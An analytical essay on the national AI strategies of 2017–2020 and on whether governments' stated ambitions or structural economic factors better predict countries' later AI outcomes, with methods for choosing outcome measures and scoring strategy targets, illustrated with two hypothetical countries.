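# National AI Strategies and Structural Economic Factors as Predictors of National AI Trajectories

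## The national AI strategies of 2017–2020 and two ways to forecast from them

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's aims for artificial intelligence and how it plans to reach them. Canada announced the first in March 2017. By the end of 2020 about fifty countries had one, and many governments had written that their countries would become world leaders or regional hubs, or would have thousands of new specialists by a named year. These statements can be read as forecasts, and enough time has passed to check them against events. Another way to forecast how a country will fare is to ignore its strategy and start from what it already had, such as its income, electricity supply and engineers.

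### How the wave ran

Surveys differ on what counts as a national AI strategy. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), an early survey for CIFAR, the research charity that the Canadian government had appointed to run its strategy, defines one as a set of coordinated policies with the clear aim of increasing the benefits of AI and reducing its harms. The United States had no strategy by this definition in late 2018, although its federal government funded a great deal of AI research. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) uses a simpler definition, under which the document must be strictly about AI and cover the whole country. Neither definition includes a digital strategy with a chapter on AI.

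Faveri and Bhasin searched 205 countries and found 49 with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. The yearly lists in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), a statistical yearbook from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), add up to 47 for 2017–2020: 3 in 2017, 6 in 2018, 24 in 2019 and 14 in 2020. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) used a stricter count, with 32 published strategies and 22 more in development, so a total above fifty is possible only if drafts and announcements are included.

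The dates also differ between editions. The 2021 edition lists the United Kingdom under 2018 and Argentina as unpublished, while the 2024 edition lists them under 2021 and 2019, respectively. The 2024 edition also lists North Korea under 2020 and omits South Korea, which looks like a mistake. Anyone testing forecasts against these lists should decide which countries and dates count before looking at the outcomes.

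Part of the 2019 peak came from the European Commission urging EU member states to have a strategy in place by mid-2019. *Building an AI World* (Kung, 2020), the second edition of the CIFAR survey, lists 16 jurisdictions as newcomers between November 2018 and January 2020, ten of them EU member states. For those ten countries, the date of adoption is weak evidence of national drive.

The main strategies follow, with titles and sums as Kung and the AI Index record them.

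| Date | Government | Document | New money named at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Canada | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | C$125 million |
| 2017 | China | Next Generation AI Development Plan | None |
| 2017 | Japan | AI Technology Strategy | None |
| 2017 | United Arab Emirates | UAE Strategy for AI | None |
| March 2018 | France | AI for Humanity | €1.5 billion |
| April 2018 | United Kingdom | AI Sector Deal | £950 million |
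| 2018 | India | National Strategy for AI: #AIforAll | None (Kung); ₹70 billion (AI Index) |
| November 2018 | Germany | AI Made in Germany | €500 million for 2019, €3 billion intended by 2025 |
| February 2019 | United States | American AI Initiative | None |
| October 2019 | Russia | National Strategy for the Development of AI | None |
| 2019 | Singapore | National AI Strategy | None |
| 2019 | South Korea | National Strategy for AI | ₩2.2 trillion |
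| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | National Strategy on Data and AI | None |

### What governments put in them

Most of the strategies resemble one another. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 strategies from 2017 to 2025, including updates, marking each element as present or absent. Support for research appears in 71, ethical use of AI in 68, building national capacity in 61 and becoming an AI leader in 59. Human rights appear as a goal in only 23 and national security in only 15, though governments may cover security in separate defence plans.

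A claim that appears in four out of five strategies does little to help a forecaster tell which countries will succeed. If "leader" meant a place in the world's top ten, most of the governments making the claim would fall short.

The measures were fairly standard. Governments founded research institutes, paid for professorships and doctoral places, opened public datasets to developers, set up ethics councils, backed start-ups and tried out AI in public services. *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021), written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compared the priority sectors of 21 countries. Nearly all had chosen health care and transport. Computing power got less attention than it does now. Kung sorted the strategies' contents into eight policy areas, none of them devoted to computing power, and the OECD formed its task force on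 AI compute only in early 2021.

The strategies differed far more in funding than in wording. Dutton found that nine of the 18 strategies then in existence had funding, ranging from under US$25 million in Australia to nearly US$2 billion in South Korea, while the other nine only guided future policy. Eight of Kung's 16 newcomers specified an amount.

The promises also differed in whether a government could keep them by itself. Estonia's government promised to fund at least 20 doctoral students in AI within two years and to hire at least eight lecturers, which a ministry can do by spending money. Finland's government aimed to make the country the global leader in applying AI, which also depends on what other countries do. Saudi Arabia's government made both kinds of promise, aiming for 20,000 trained specialists, US$20 billion of investment and at least 300 start-ups, all by 2030. A target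 is a claim with a date and a test, like each of the Saudi ones.

Governments mainly wanted growth. Industrial use was the top priority in eight of Dutton's 18 strategies and research in seven, and he cites the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that AI could add US$13 trillion of economic activity by 2030. Fear of falling behind was a close second motive. In 2022, Bareis and Katzenbach studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. According to the summary in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), they found that all four countries portrayed AI as inevitable and disruptive, which made state leadership seem necessary. This belief gives ministers a reason to publish a strategy even without a budget for it.

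### Two ways to forecast

One method forecasts from the goals stated in the strategies. The forecaster identifies what each government said its country would achieve and chooses an outcome measure, such as the number of models released or the share of people using AI. The forecaster then ranks countries by their governments' ambition, using a code from 0 (no strategy) to 3 (a claim to world leadership) to apply the same rule to each. The method benefits from governments' knowledge of budgets and negotiations that outsiders cannot see. However, a minister who gains from sounding ambitious in 2019 will probably be out of office by the target date.

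The other method forecasts from structural factors instead of the strategy documents. These are slow-changing features of a country, such as income, capital, electricity supply, population, skills or industries. The forecaster takes their values from before the strategy appeared, combines them into a ranking of countries, and compares it with the later ranking on the outcome. The usual measure is a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two orderings of the same countries agree. There is some reason to expect this method to have predictive value. AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026) reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, at a pace that varies by country and correlates strongly with GDP per person. However, that correlation was observed afterwards, and a forecast can use only the earlier figures.

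Structural forecasting also has weaknesses. Structural factors move slowly, but they are not fixed. The same AIhub summary reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, with an 80% fall in the last year alone, though the number already there changes more slowly. Many structural factors also rise together, since rich countries tend to have more capital, more graduates and better grids. With about fifty countries to compare, it is hard to tell which factors affect the outcome.

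I worry more about hindsight. A forecaster in 2026 knows that chips and electricity mattered, but most officials who drafted strategies in 2018 did not. A fair test should therefore include only factors that someone could have justified choosing at the time. Both methods must also beat the persistence baseline, which forecasts that each country will keep the position it already holds.

Two hypothetical countries show how the two methods can give different forecasts. In 2019 Norland has 6 million people, an income per person of $25,000, a strained power grid and few AI researchers. Its government publishes a plan to be among the world's five leading AI nations by 2026, with $300 million for institutes and scholarships. Sudria has 60 million people, an income per person of $50,000, spare generating capacity and several large software companies. Its government publishes a short paper on ethics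 and research grants and makes no claim to AI leadership. A forecast based on the ambition of each strategy ranks Norland first, while one based on structural factors ranks Sudria first by a wide margin.

Suppose that by 2026 Sudria hosts forty times as many AI chips as Norland and has released fifteen notable models to Norland's one. Ranking the countries by structural factors gave the right order on both measures. But 38% of working-age Norlanders use AI tools, against 33% of Sudrians, because Norland's schools and public offices adopted them early. Ranking the countries by the ambition of their strategies was more accurate on that measure, even though Norland was far from the top five.

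### Prediction, causation and revealed intention

Norland's failure to reach the top five does not show how valuable its strategy was. People ask three different questions about a strategy and often mistake the answer to one for the answer to another.

The demanding test of **prediction** is whether forecasting the outcome (Y) from the structural factors (X) and the strategy (S) together is more accurate than forecasting it from the structural factors alone. A strategy can fail this test even when countries with bold strategies tend to have good outcomes, because governments with large technology industries have more reason to write boldly, and those industries would produce the good outcomes anyway.

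**Causation** concerns the difference between Y in a country that adopted a strategy and Y in the same country had it not. Nobody can observe the second figure, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance from similar countries that adopted a strategy later or not at all. Norland might have trained 4,000 specialists where it would otherwise have trained 1,000. Its strategy would then have quadrupled the number trained, despite being a very poor forecast of that number. It is also easy to assume that a strategy caused the growth that followed it. In November 2020 CIFAR published a progress report on Canada's strategy that highlighted substantial growth in Canadian AI, and the AI Index lists that growth among the strategy's outcomes. Growth after a strategy does not by itself show that the strategy caused it, since a country without one could have grown in the same years.

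Publishing a strategy can also affect the outcome it is used to predict. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, reports that Bareis and Katzenbach call national strategies performative politics, meaning that the stories governments tell help bring particular versions of AI into being. If investors and students believe Norland's plan and act on it, they help make the forecast true. A forecaster can still use such a strategy, but an official deciding whether to write another one has to know how much of the effect came from the announcement and how much from the $300 million.

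**Revealed intention** concerns what the government will do next: what it will fund, which rules it will pass, and which agreements it will sign. A strategy may predict these actions well but still be a poor guide to Y. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns against treating its data on strategies as a measure of progress rather than policy intent, because the data record what governments published, not how well they carried it out.

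A strategy document may not even show what a government intends to do. Dutton notes that outside task forces wrote some of the unfunded documents, recommending policies that no government had committed to. A budget line, a deadline and a named office in charge are better evidence of intention. Galindo and colleagues describe how France coordinates its AI policy from within the Prime Minister's Office and how Singapore created a National AI Office to coordinate its own.

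Kung avoided causal claims and ended with questions for others to answer, including how far governments had followed through on their strategies and how the strategies had affected recruitment, research output and economic activity. The question about follow-through relates to what governments intended and the others to what the strategies caused, and a country can carry out its strategy without the strategy having any visible effect.

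### Choosing which governments to watch

An official with enough staff to follow ten governments closely has to choose which ten. As AI systems grow more capable, the choices of a few states will affect all the others. These are the states whose companies build frontier models (the most generally capable of their time), those that host the chips, and those that control a step in the supply chain. Stanford HAI reports that advanced models and large-scale compute remain concentrated in a small number of countries, while more and more governments pursue sovereign AI strategies, meaning plans for greater control over the AI their countries depend on.

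If strategies predict well, the official can start from the documents, which are public and quick to read. If structure predicts better, the watch list should be based on capital, power and skills, and it will include some governments that wrote very little. Watching a country like Norland would only waste time, but overlooking one like Sudria could mean that a large share of the world's AI chips ends up under a government with which nobody working on safety rules has had a serious conversation.

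How often to revise the list of important countries depends on whether national strategies change outcomes. If they do, a new and well-funded plan is a reason to look again at a country that seemed unimportant. If they do not, the list changes only as fast as countries build power stations and university systems, which leaves years to prepare. The scale of private investment is one reason to doubt the effect of government plans. Stanford HAI estimates US public spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion for 2013–2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone.

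A government's intentions matter most in countries that already have the means to act on them. Chips and electricity indicate that a government could shape how companies build and use frontier models, but not whether it would rather regulate those companies, subsidise them or join other states in testing their models. Its national AI strategy may be the best public evidence of that preference.

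## Choosing which outcomes to forecast

A country's "AI trajectory" can mean the advanced models its companies build, the number of chips in its data centres, the investment in its start-ups, its people's use of AI, or its rank in an index that combines all of these. Countries that do well on one measure often do badly on another, so the choice of measure can decide which forecasting method looks better.

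In late 2018 the United Arab Emirates had a national AI strategy and the United States, by Dutton's definition, did not. A forecaster who ranked the two countries on that basis would have put the Emirates first. In 2026 that forecast is right about the share of people who use AI, where the Emirates lead the world and the United States is 21st, but badly wrong about models, chips and investment. A forecast based on the size of each economy would have been wrong about use but right about the other three.

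### Notable models

The research group Epoch AI lists a model as notable if it is state of the art, historically significant or highly cited. Of the models on that list released in 2025, Stanford HAI counts 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 1 each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Of the five measures in common use, the count of notable models comes closest to measuring who builds frontier AI.

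The list is a hand-picked selection rather than a complete count. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution based there, so a model with authors in two countries counts twice. Each model has equal weight, whether it came from OpenAI, which had 19 on the 2025 list, or the University of Illinois, which had 3. When a country's total is small, it can depend on one organisation. For example, LG AI Research had four models on the list, and South Korea had five in total.

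Ties are a bigger problem for forecasting. The 2025 list has only 95 models, so most of the fifty or so countries with early strategies almost certainly have none. A rank correlation across all of them depends heavily on how the forecaster treats the countries tied at zero. It is safer to forecast first which countries will have any notable model, and then the order among those that do.

A count with a fixed threshold removes some of the judgement. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* includes only models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. These models cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, but the low end of that range is cheap compared with frontier models. Epoch AI, which supplies the data, must estimate the number of operations when developers do not disclose it, and may miss models that developers keep secret.

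### AI compute: location, ownership and use

AI compute is the stock of specialised chips that train and run models. Analysts usually convert different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 based on each chip's maximum rated speed, which is only a rough guide to its performance on real work.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. The estimate, from October 2026, relies on customs records. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the performance of known AI supercomputers and found about 75% of it in the United States and 15% in China. The two methods agree on the order, but the second puts China's share about one and a half times as high. The Federal Reserve (2026) advises reading Chinese supercomputer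 data as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

A count of data centres is a poor substitute for a measure of computing capacity. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but a small server hall and a giant AI site each add one to that total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

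Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This figure measures ownership, and its closeness to the 72% of compute located in the United States is a coincidence. US companies own chips in other countries, and other owners have chips in the United States.

China's share also depends on the definition. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the total, compared with about 25% for Google alone. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is almost 4% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI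 reports worldwide, so including that many smuggled chips would nearly double the Chinese share.

Knowing where chips are and who owns them is not enough to tell who uses them. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon.

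Suppose a US cloud company builds a data centre in Sudria, the larger of the two hypothetical countries, and rents it to a developer in a third country. The chips count towards Sudria's total if they are counted by location, but towards the US total if they are counted by ownership. Sudria's government controls the land, the grid connection and the permits, while the US government can regulate the owner and restrict chip exports. An official who wants to know which governments could affect frontier AI therefore needs both figures. Location is the better measure for testing forecasts about Sudria because it depends on conditions that Sudria has some control over, such as its electricity supply.

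### Private investment

Private AI investment is the money that private investors put into a country's AI start-ups in a year. Stanford HAI estimates that it was $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) lists $67.2 billion for the United States and $7.8 billion for China in 2023. The gap in venture capital widened in 2025, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper.

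The private investment measure covers start-ups, so it leaves out state money such as China's $47.5 billion semiconductor fund and what companies like Google or Alibaba spend on data centres from their own revenue. It therefore probably understates AI spending most in countries where governments or established companies pay for it.

Investment is also a weak sign of results, because investors fund companies they expect to succeed and are sometimes wrong. Since available capital is one of the structural factors a forecaster may want to test, investment is safer as a predictor than as an outcome.

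### AI adoption

The AI adoption rate is the share of a country's working-age people who use generative AI tools. Microsoft publishes quarterly estimates, which covered 147 economies in the second quarter of 2026 (MediaPost, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls*, 2026). That quarter, the rate among people aged 15 to 64 was 18.8% worldwide, 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same data, reports 40.6% for South Korea and 33.0% for the United States.

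The adoption rate leaves out how much people use AI and what they use it for. A Singaporean who uses an American chatbot counts towards Singapore's rate, so a country can lead on adoption while depending on foreign companies for every model its people use. Income, occupations and industries may explain much of the variation in adoption between countries.

AI adoption figures from different sources are hard to compare. AIhub's figure, 53% of the population, is nearly three times Microsoft's world rate, which suggests that the two count different people or different kinds of use. Microsoft, in *Global AI adoption in 2025*, acknowledges that no single metric is perfect but calls its own the strongest available for comparing countries. A forecaster can reasonably choose either source but has to use the same one for every country.

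### Composite rankings

A composite ranking combines many indicators into one score. A forecaster who uses one does not have to choose between models, chips and users, but accepts the weights set by the ranking's creators.

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a good example because its method is public. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) scored 36 countries on 42 indicators. The tool rescales each indicator from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest, averages them within eight groups called pillars, and then averages the pillars. Four senior members of the AI Index team proposed weights, and the tool uses the median of their proposals.

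One of the 42 indicators is whether the country has a national AI strategy. It has 10 of the 26 weight points in the policy and governance pillar, and that pillar has 4 of the 35 points in the whole index:

(10 / 26) × (4 / 35) × 100 ≈ 4.4 points

A country with a strategy scores about 4.4 points more out of 100 than an identical country without one, even if the government never carries out the strategy. In the 2023 ranking, France was sixth with 22.54 points and Singapore was tenth with 18.15. Without its strategy, France would have scored 18.14 and ranked tenth or lower.

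By 2023 most of the 36 countries probably had a strategy, so the indicator for having one did little to distinguish them. It is a bigger problem in before-and-after comparisons. A country that published a strategy in 2019 gains points for it that year, so a researcher who compares its 2018 and 2020 scores will count those points as an effect of the strategy. A strategy may also increase the number of AI laws passed and mentions of AI in parliament, which other indicators in the same pillar count.

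Stanford HAI cited the United Arab Emirates' fifth place in 2023 as an example of how political focus can improve a country's position. That may be true, since the Emirates also did well on investment and models, but the score includes political activity, so it cannot test this claim. The tool lets users change the weights, so a forecaster can set the policy pillar's weight to zero and recalculate the ranking.

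The second problem is that ranks change when the method changes. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) added a year of data and replaced the separate education and diversity pillars with a new talent pillar. It also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 23, according to AI Spectrum India. The table compares the top five in each edition, using the 2025 scores reported in Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*.

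| Place | 2024 edition (data for 2023) | 2025 edition (data for 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, 70.06 | United States, 78.60 |
| 2 | China, 40.17 | China, 36.95 |
| 3 | United Kingdom, 27.21 | India, 21.59 |
| 4 | India, 25.54 | South Korea, 17.24 |
| 5 | United Arab Emirates, 22.72 | United Kingdom, 16.64 |

France, South Korea, Germany, Japan and Singapore ranked sixth to tenth in the 2024 edition. South Korea rose three places between editions, and the United Arab Emirates fell out of the top five.

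The new edition also recalculated the 2023 rankings. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* reports that India climbed from seventh in 2023 to third in 2024 and that the United Kingdom rose from sixth to fifth. But the 2024 edition had ranked India fourth and the United Kingdom third for 2023. Someone comparing the two published editions would conclude that India had risen one place and the United Kingdom had fallen two.

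Below the top two or three countries, scores are so close that small changes in weights can change the ranking, as Fattorini and colleagues warn. The leaders keep their places, but composite indices can disagree about whether the gap between them is growing or shrinking. The gap between the United States and China was about 30 points in the 2024 edition of Stanford's index and about 42 in the next. In a Chinese state research institute's index, described by 刘, it narrowed from 22 points in 2023 to 18 in 2025.

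### Totals and figures per person

Stanford's tool can also adjust its scores for population. Fattorini and colleagues found that Luxembourg then came first for 2023, with 46.84 points, ahead of Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. Luxembourg was not in the top ten on totals. It has fewer than a million people, so very little activity gives it a high figure per person. A single notable model would give it about ten times as many notable models per person as the United States had in 2025.

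Some rankings that appear to measure totals also include per-person figures. Luxembourg came third in the tool's economic index for 2023, narrowly behind China, even without adjustment for population. Several of the index's indicators are rates, such as the share of workers with AI skills and the net migration of AI talent.

Adoption is also a rate. The United States has more than twenty times as many working-age people as the Emirates, so it has roughly ten times as many AI users despite ranking 20 places lower in adoption. Per-person figures are useful for comparing how widely people use AI, but totals are better for judging which governments could affect the world's most capable systems, because the number of chips a training run needs doesn't depend on a country's population.

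### Fixing the measures in advance

The best protection against choosing a flattering measure is to choose before comparing any outcome with the forecasts. Hindsight can distort this choice too, so each measure also needs a written reason that would have made sense in 2020. The following rule covers the main choices:

1. Start from the decision that the forecast will serve. For an official choosing which governments to watch on frontier AI, the main measures are total notable models and AI compute by location. For a minister who wants citizens to benefit from AI, the main measure is the adoption rate.
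2. Reject any measure that includes the predictor. A composite with a strategy indicator cannot test strategies, and private investment cannot test available capital.
3. Write down the source, the edition, the years, the choice between totals and figures per person, and the treatment of ties and missing countries. Save a copy of the data too. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, so the count for a past year can change.
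4. Publish the list of measures, then report the result on every one of them, including those where the favoured method loses.

Structural factors may predict compute better, while national strategies predict adoption better. The forecaster should then report both results, because averaging them into one overall score would require weights, and the choice of weights could determine which method scores higher.

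## Turning a strategy into claims that can be scored

National AI strategies mix budget figures, hopes and accounts of work already under way. *Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024) compares 14 of them, ranging from 28 to 154 pages. To judge whether a strategy came true, evaluators first have to break it into separate claims, each with its own test.

Political scientists have scored election promises since the 1960s. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) covers 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries. The researchers identified the pledges in each party's programme and then judged whether the party had kept them. The same approach works for AI strategies, with a few changes.

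### Find the original text

The scorer needs the document that the government itself adopted, in the original language and with its date. Lists compiled by others often point to a different document. Tjondronegoro's entry for France is the report that Cédric Villani and his team wrote at the prime minister's request, and the entry for Canada is a paper from an industry council, neither of which committed a government to anything.

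Summaries of a strategy can also misstate its contents. Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, describe China's 2017 plan as having no quantitative metrics, although the plan gives target sizes for China's AI industry in 2020, 2025 and 2030. They recommend the OECD's online policy collection as a starting point for finding strategies, which is sensible if the scorer then reads the strategies in full.

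Governments also revise their strategies. Germany published its strategy in 2018 and updated it in 2020. Each version needs its own entry, because the officials who wrote the update had seen two more years of events.

### Extract the claims

Thomson and colleagues count a statement as a pledge if evidence could show whether the promised action or result happened. How firmly it is worded matters much less. They count a party's statement that it "favours" a particular tax cut, but not a promise of a government respectful of families.

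A target in an AI strategy also needs a date. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked 45 requirements that two executive orders and one law on AI placed on US federal agencies. They separated requirements with a deadline from those without one and from ongoing duties with no specific product. Requirements with a deadline were generally easy to check, but the others were often ambiguous. A scorer should list undated claims too, but not invent deadlines for them.

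An indicator such as "number of AI researchers" becomes a target only when the government adds a figure and a year. Argentina's 2019 plan defines more than 70 indicators but does not name the source of the data, according to Pelissari and colleagues.

Two people should extract the claims separately and then compare lists, because people disagree more about what counts as a claim than about how to score it. When nine of Thomson's team marked the pledges in part of one Canadian manifesto, the average pair agreed on 74% of them. When seven researchers judged whether parties had kept 40 pledges, the average pair agreed on 93%. The second task was easier partly because a country specialist had already collected the evidence for everyone.

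### Separate inputs from outcomes

Most claims in a strategy belong to one of five kinds.

| Kind of claim | Invented example | Input or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Money to be spent | $50 million a year for AI institutes until 2025 | Input |
| People to be trained | 3,000 graduates of state-funded AI courses by 2025 | Input |
| Industry size | AI companies with $2 billion of revenue by 2030 | Outcome |
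| World rank | A place in the top ten by 2030 | Outcome |
| Vague aspiration | A society ready for AI | Neither |

A government can meet an input target, such as a research budget or a number of university posts, largely by spending money or giving orders. An outcome target, such as a market share or a world rank, also depends on companies, investors and other governments. Rank targets are the hardest to meet, since only five countries can be in the top five however well the others do.

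Mixing the two kinds of target produces a flattering score. A government could fund nineteen small programmes, miss its one target for world rank and report that it had met 95% of its targets. Election pledges are also kept more often when they are easier to keep. In Thomson and colleagues' data, governing parties at least partly fulfilled 59% of their pledges overall, but 89% of those that only promised to keep things as they were.

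Governments can still miss input targets. France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), found that the state had budgeted €1.1 billion for the second phase of its AI strategy in 2023–2025, a third less than it had announced. By the end of June 2025 it had used 35% of that. A test of a spending target therefore has to specify whether it counts money announced, budgeted or paid.

Another useful check is whether the strategy gives any means of reaching a goal. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, sort the ways a policy can address part of the AI supply chain into six modes:

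- Fund: provide or commit public money through subsidies, investment or procurement.
- Restrict: limit an activity through bans, licences or controls.
- Monitor: list, survey or assess an activity without placing a duty on anyone.
- Aspire: state a goal without an instrument to carry it out.
- Require: impose a duty, such as reporting or disclosure.
- Facilitate: make an activity easier, for instance through permits, visas or priority for grid connections.

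The scorer can write the relevant modes beside each claim. A plan to double the number of data centres is labelled "aspire" if it only sets that target, but "facilitate" if it also shortens the wait for permits. The modes describe what is written in the strategy, so a funding commitment is still labelled "fund" if a later finance minister cancels it.

### Fix the test, then give one of four verdicts

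The scorer records each target's starting value, definition, data source and deadline before looking up the result. The test must measure what the strategy itself claimed. Brookings' *Winners and losers in the fulfillment of national artificial intelligence aspirations* instead compares countries on their supercomputers, spending, start-ups, patents, research papers and technically trained people. This shows which countries have the resources for AI, but it uses the same measures whatever each government promised, so a small country could keep every promise in its plan and still rank near the bottom.

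Progress towards a numerical target is the share of the planned change that happened by the deadline:

progress = (result − starting value) / (target − starting value)

A target is *met* if progress is at least 1, *partly met* if it is at least 0.5 and *missed* if it is lower. Suppose a government planned to raise AI revenue from $1 billion to $3 billion and reached $1.8 billion. That is 60% of the target figure, but revenue rose by only $0.8 billion of the planned $2 billion, so progress is 0.4 and the target is missed. The 0.5 cut-off is a convention, and scorers can use a different one if they choose it in advance.

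The fourth verdict is *cannot be scored*. It applies when the claim is too vague to test or when nobody has published the evidence, and the scorer should note which reason applies. This may be the most common verdict. Lawrence and colleagues could not confirm from public documents whether agencies had carried out 26 of 45 requirements, even though these were legal duties.

Leaving out claims that cannot be scored can make a strategy look much better or worse than it was. If three claims were met, two were missed and five cannot be scored, the strategy met 60% of its scored claims but could have met anywhere from 30% to 80% of all ten. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting the 60%.

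### Code the ambition and the money

Verdicts come years after publication. A forecast needs numbers that are available when the strategy appears, and two are enough for most purposes.

The ambition code runs from 0 to 3. A country gets 0 if it has no strategy, 1 if its strategy makes no claim to lead, 2 if it claims to lead in a region or a named field, and 3 if it claims a place among the world's leaders overall. The scorer uses the highest claim the government makes for the whole country and copies the sentence that justifies the code. "A leader in AI for farming" gets 2, and "world-class research" gets 1 because it does not claim to be ahead of anyone. The grades matter because most strategies contain some claim to lead.

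Funded commitment is the public money pledged per year as a share of GDP:

funded commitment = (public money pledged / years covered) / annual GDP

Announced sums have to be divided by the number of years they cover, which ranges from one to ten. Private money also has to be subtracted. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial Intelligence ambition* (2024), the EU's target of €20 billion for 2018–2020 covered both public and private investment, while the European Commission planned to contribute €1.5 billion.

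Funded commitment is divided by GDP, so it measures effort and can be high in a country that spends very little in total. A forecaster interested in frontier models should also record total spending.

### Strategies as signals

Scoring assumes that the government meant every claim. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* starts from the possibility that some governments did not. It applies signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence used in the 1970s to explain how job applicants show employers abilities that employers cannot observe directly. Similarly, a government knows more about its intentions than readers of its strategy do.

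Brookings classifies statements by whether the government meant to send the message and whether other evidence supports it.

| | Supported by other evidence | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Traditional signal: an accurate figure for research spending | Opportunistic signal: a promise of better public services from a government that wants AI for warfare |
| Not deliberate | Inadvertent disclosure: a large infrastructure budget that reveals a weakness | Mixed signal: a statement that public data will be anonymous, which turns out to be wrong |

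Some statements in national AI plans are sincere, some are opportunistic, some are mistaken and some reveal more than the government intended. Fatima, Desouza and colleagues (2021) applied this scheme in *What explains governments interest in artificial intelligence* by comparing five themes in 34 national plans with national conditions such as democracy, effective government and support for technology. They judged the statements on research and data to be deliberate and true, those on ethics and governance to be true but inadvertent, and those on the use of AI in public services to be poorly supported.

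Intention proved hard to code. Brookings classes democracies' statements on public services as deliberate signals and those of authoritarian governments as inadvertent ones, but the final table of Fatima and colleagues reverses this. If the same analysis can produce both classifications, a scorer is unlikely to code motives consistently and should leave them out of the verdicts.

The evidence on whether the plans' claims proved true is also indirect, because Fatima and colleagues compared the plans with general conditions in each country, not with what the governments later did. A country with weak institutions might still have opened the AI health service it promised.

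The signalling view is more useful for deciding how much weight a statement deserves. Brookings gives the example of a used-car seller who calls a car reliable but refuses to offer a warranty. Money in a budget works somewhat like a warranty, because a government that does not mean what it writes has little reason to fund it. But a large budget can also inadvertently reveal a weakness, since governments may spend most where they are furthest behind. A high funded commitment is therefore not necessarily a sign that a country will end up ahead.

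### A worked example

Norland, the smaller of the two hypothetical countries, published its strategy in 2019, when its GDP was about $150 billion. The strategy sets three targets and ends by promising "a society ready for AI". It gives no test for that promise, so the scorer marks it "cannot be scored". The scorer lists the three targets as follows.

| Target | Kind and mode | Test | Result | Verdict |
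|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million of new money for institutes and scholarships, 2020–2025 | Input; fund | Payments in the audited accounts, leaving out programmes already in the 2019 budget | $180 million | Partly met |
| 3,500 AI specialists trained by the end of 2025 | Input; fund | Graduates of state-funded master's and doctoral courses in AI since 2020 | 4,000 | Met |
| A place among the world's five leading AI nations by 2026 | Outcome; aspire | Rank by AI compute located in the country, starting from 33rd | 31st | Missed |

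The government paid out $300 million, but $120 million of it went to doctoral grants that were already in the 2019 budget. New spending was $180 million, so progress on spending was 180 / 300 = 0.6. Progress on rank was (33 − 31) / (33 − 5) = 0.07.

Norland's ambition code is 3. Its funded commitment, taken at face value, is $50 million a year, or 0.033% of GDP. Anyone who checked the 2019 budget could have seen that only $30 million a year was new, which lowers the commitment to 0.02% of GDP.

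The results on input targets are one met and one partly met, and the only outcome target is missed by a wide margin.

The verdict on Norland's rank target depended on setting the test in advance. In Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025, one model was enough to tie for fourth place. If Norland's only notable model had come out that year, a scorer who chose the measure afterwards could have declared the target met.

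### Common errors

Old money presented as new, as in Norland's doctoral grants, is probably the easiest error to miss, because the announced total is correct. Scorers can correct for it by subtracting any programme that was already in the budget the year before the strategy.

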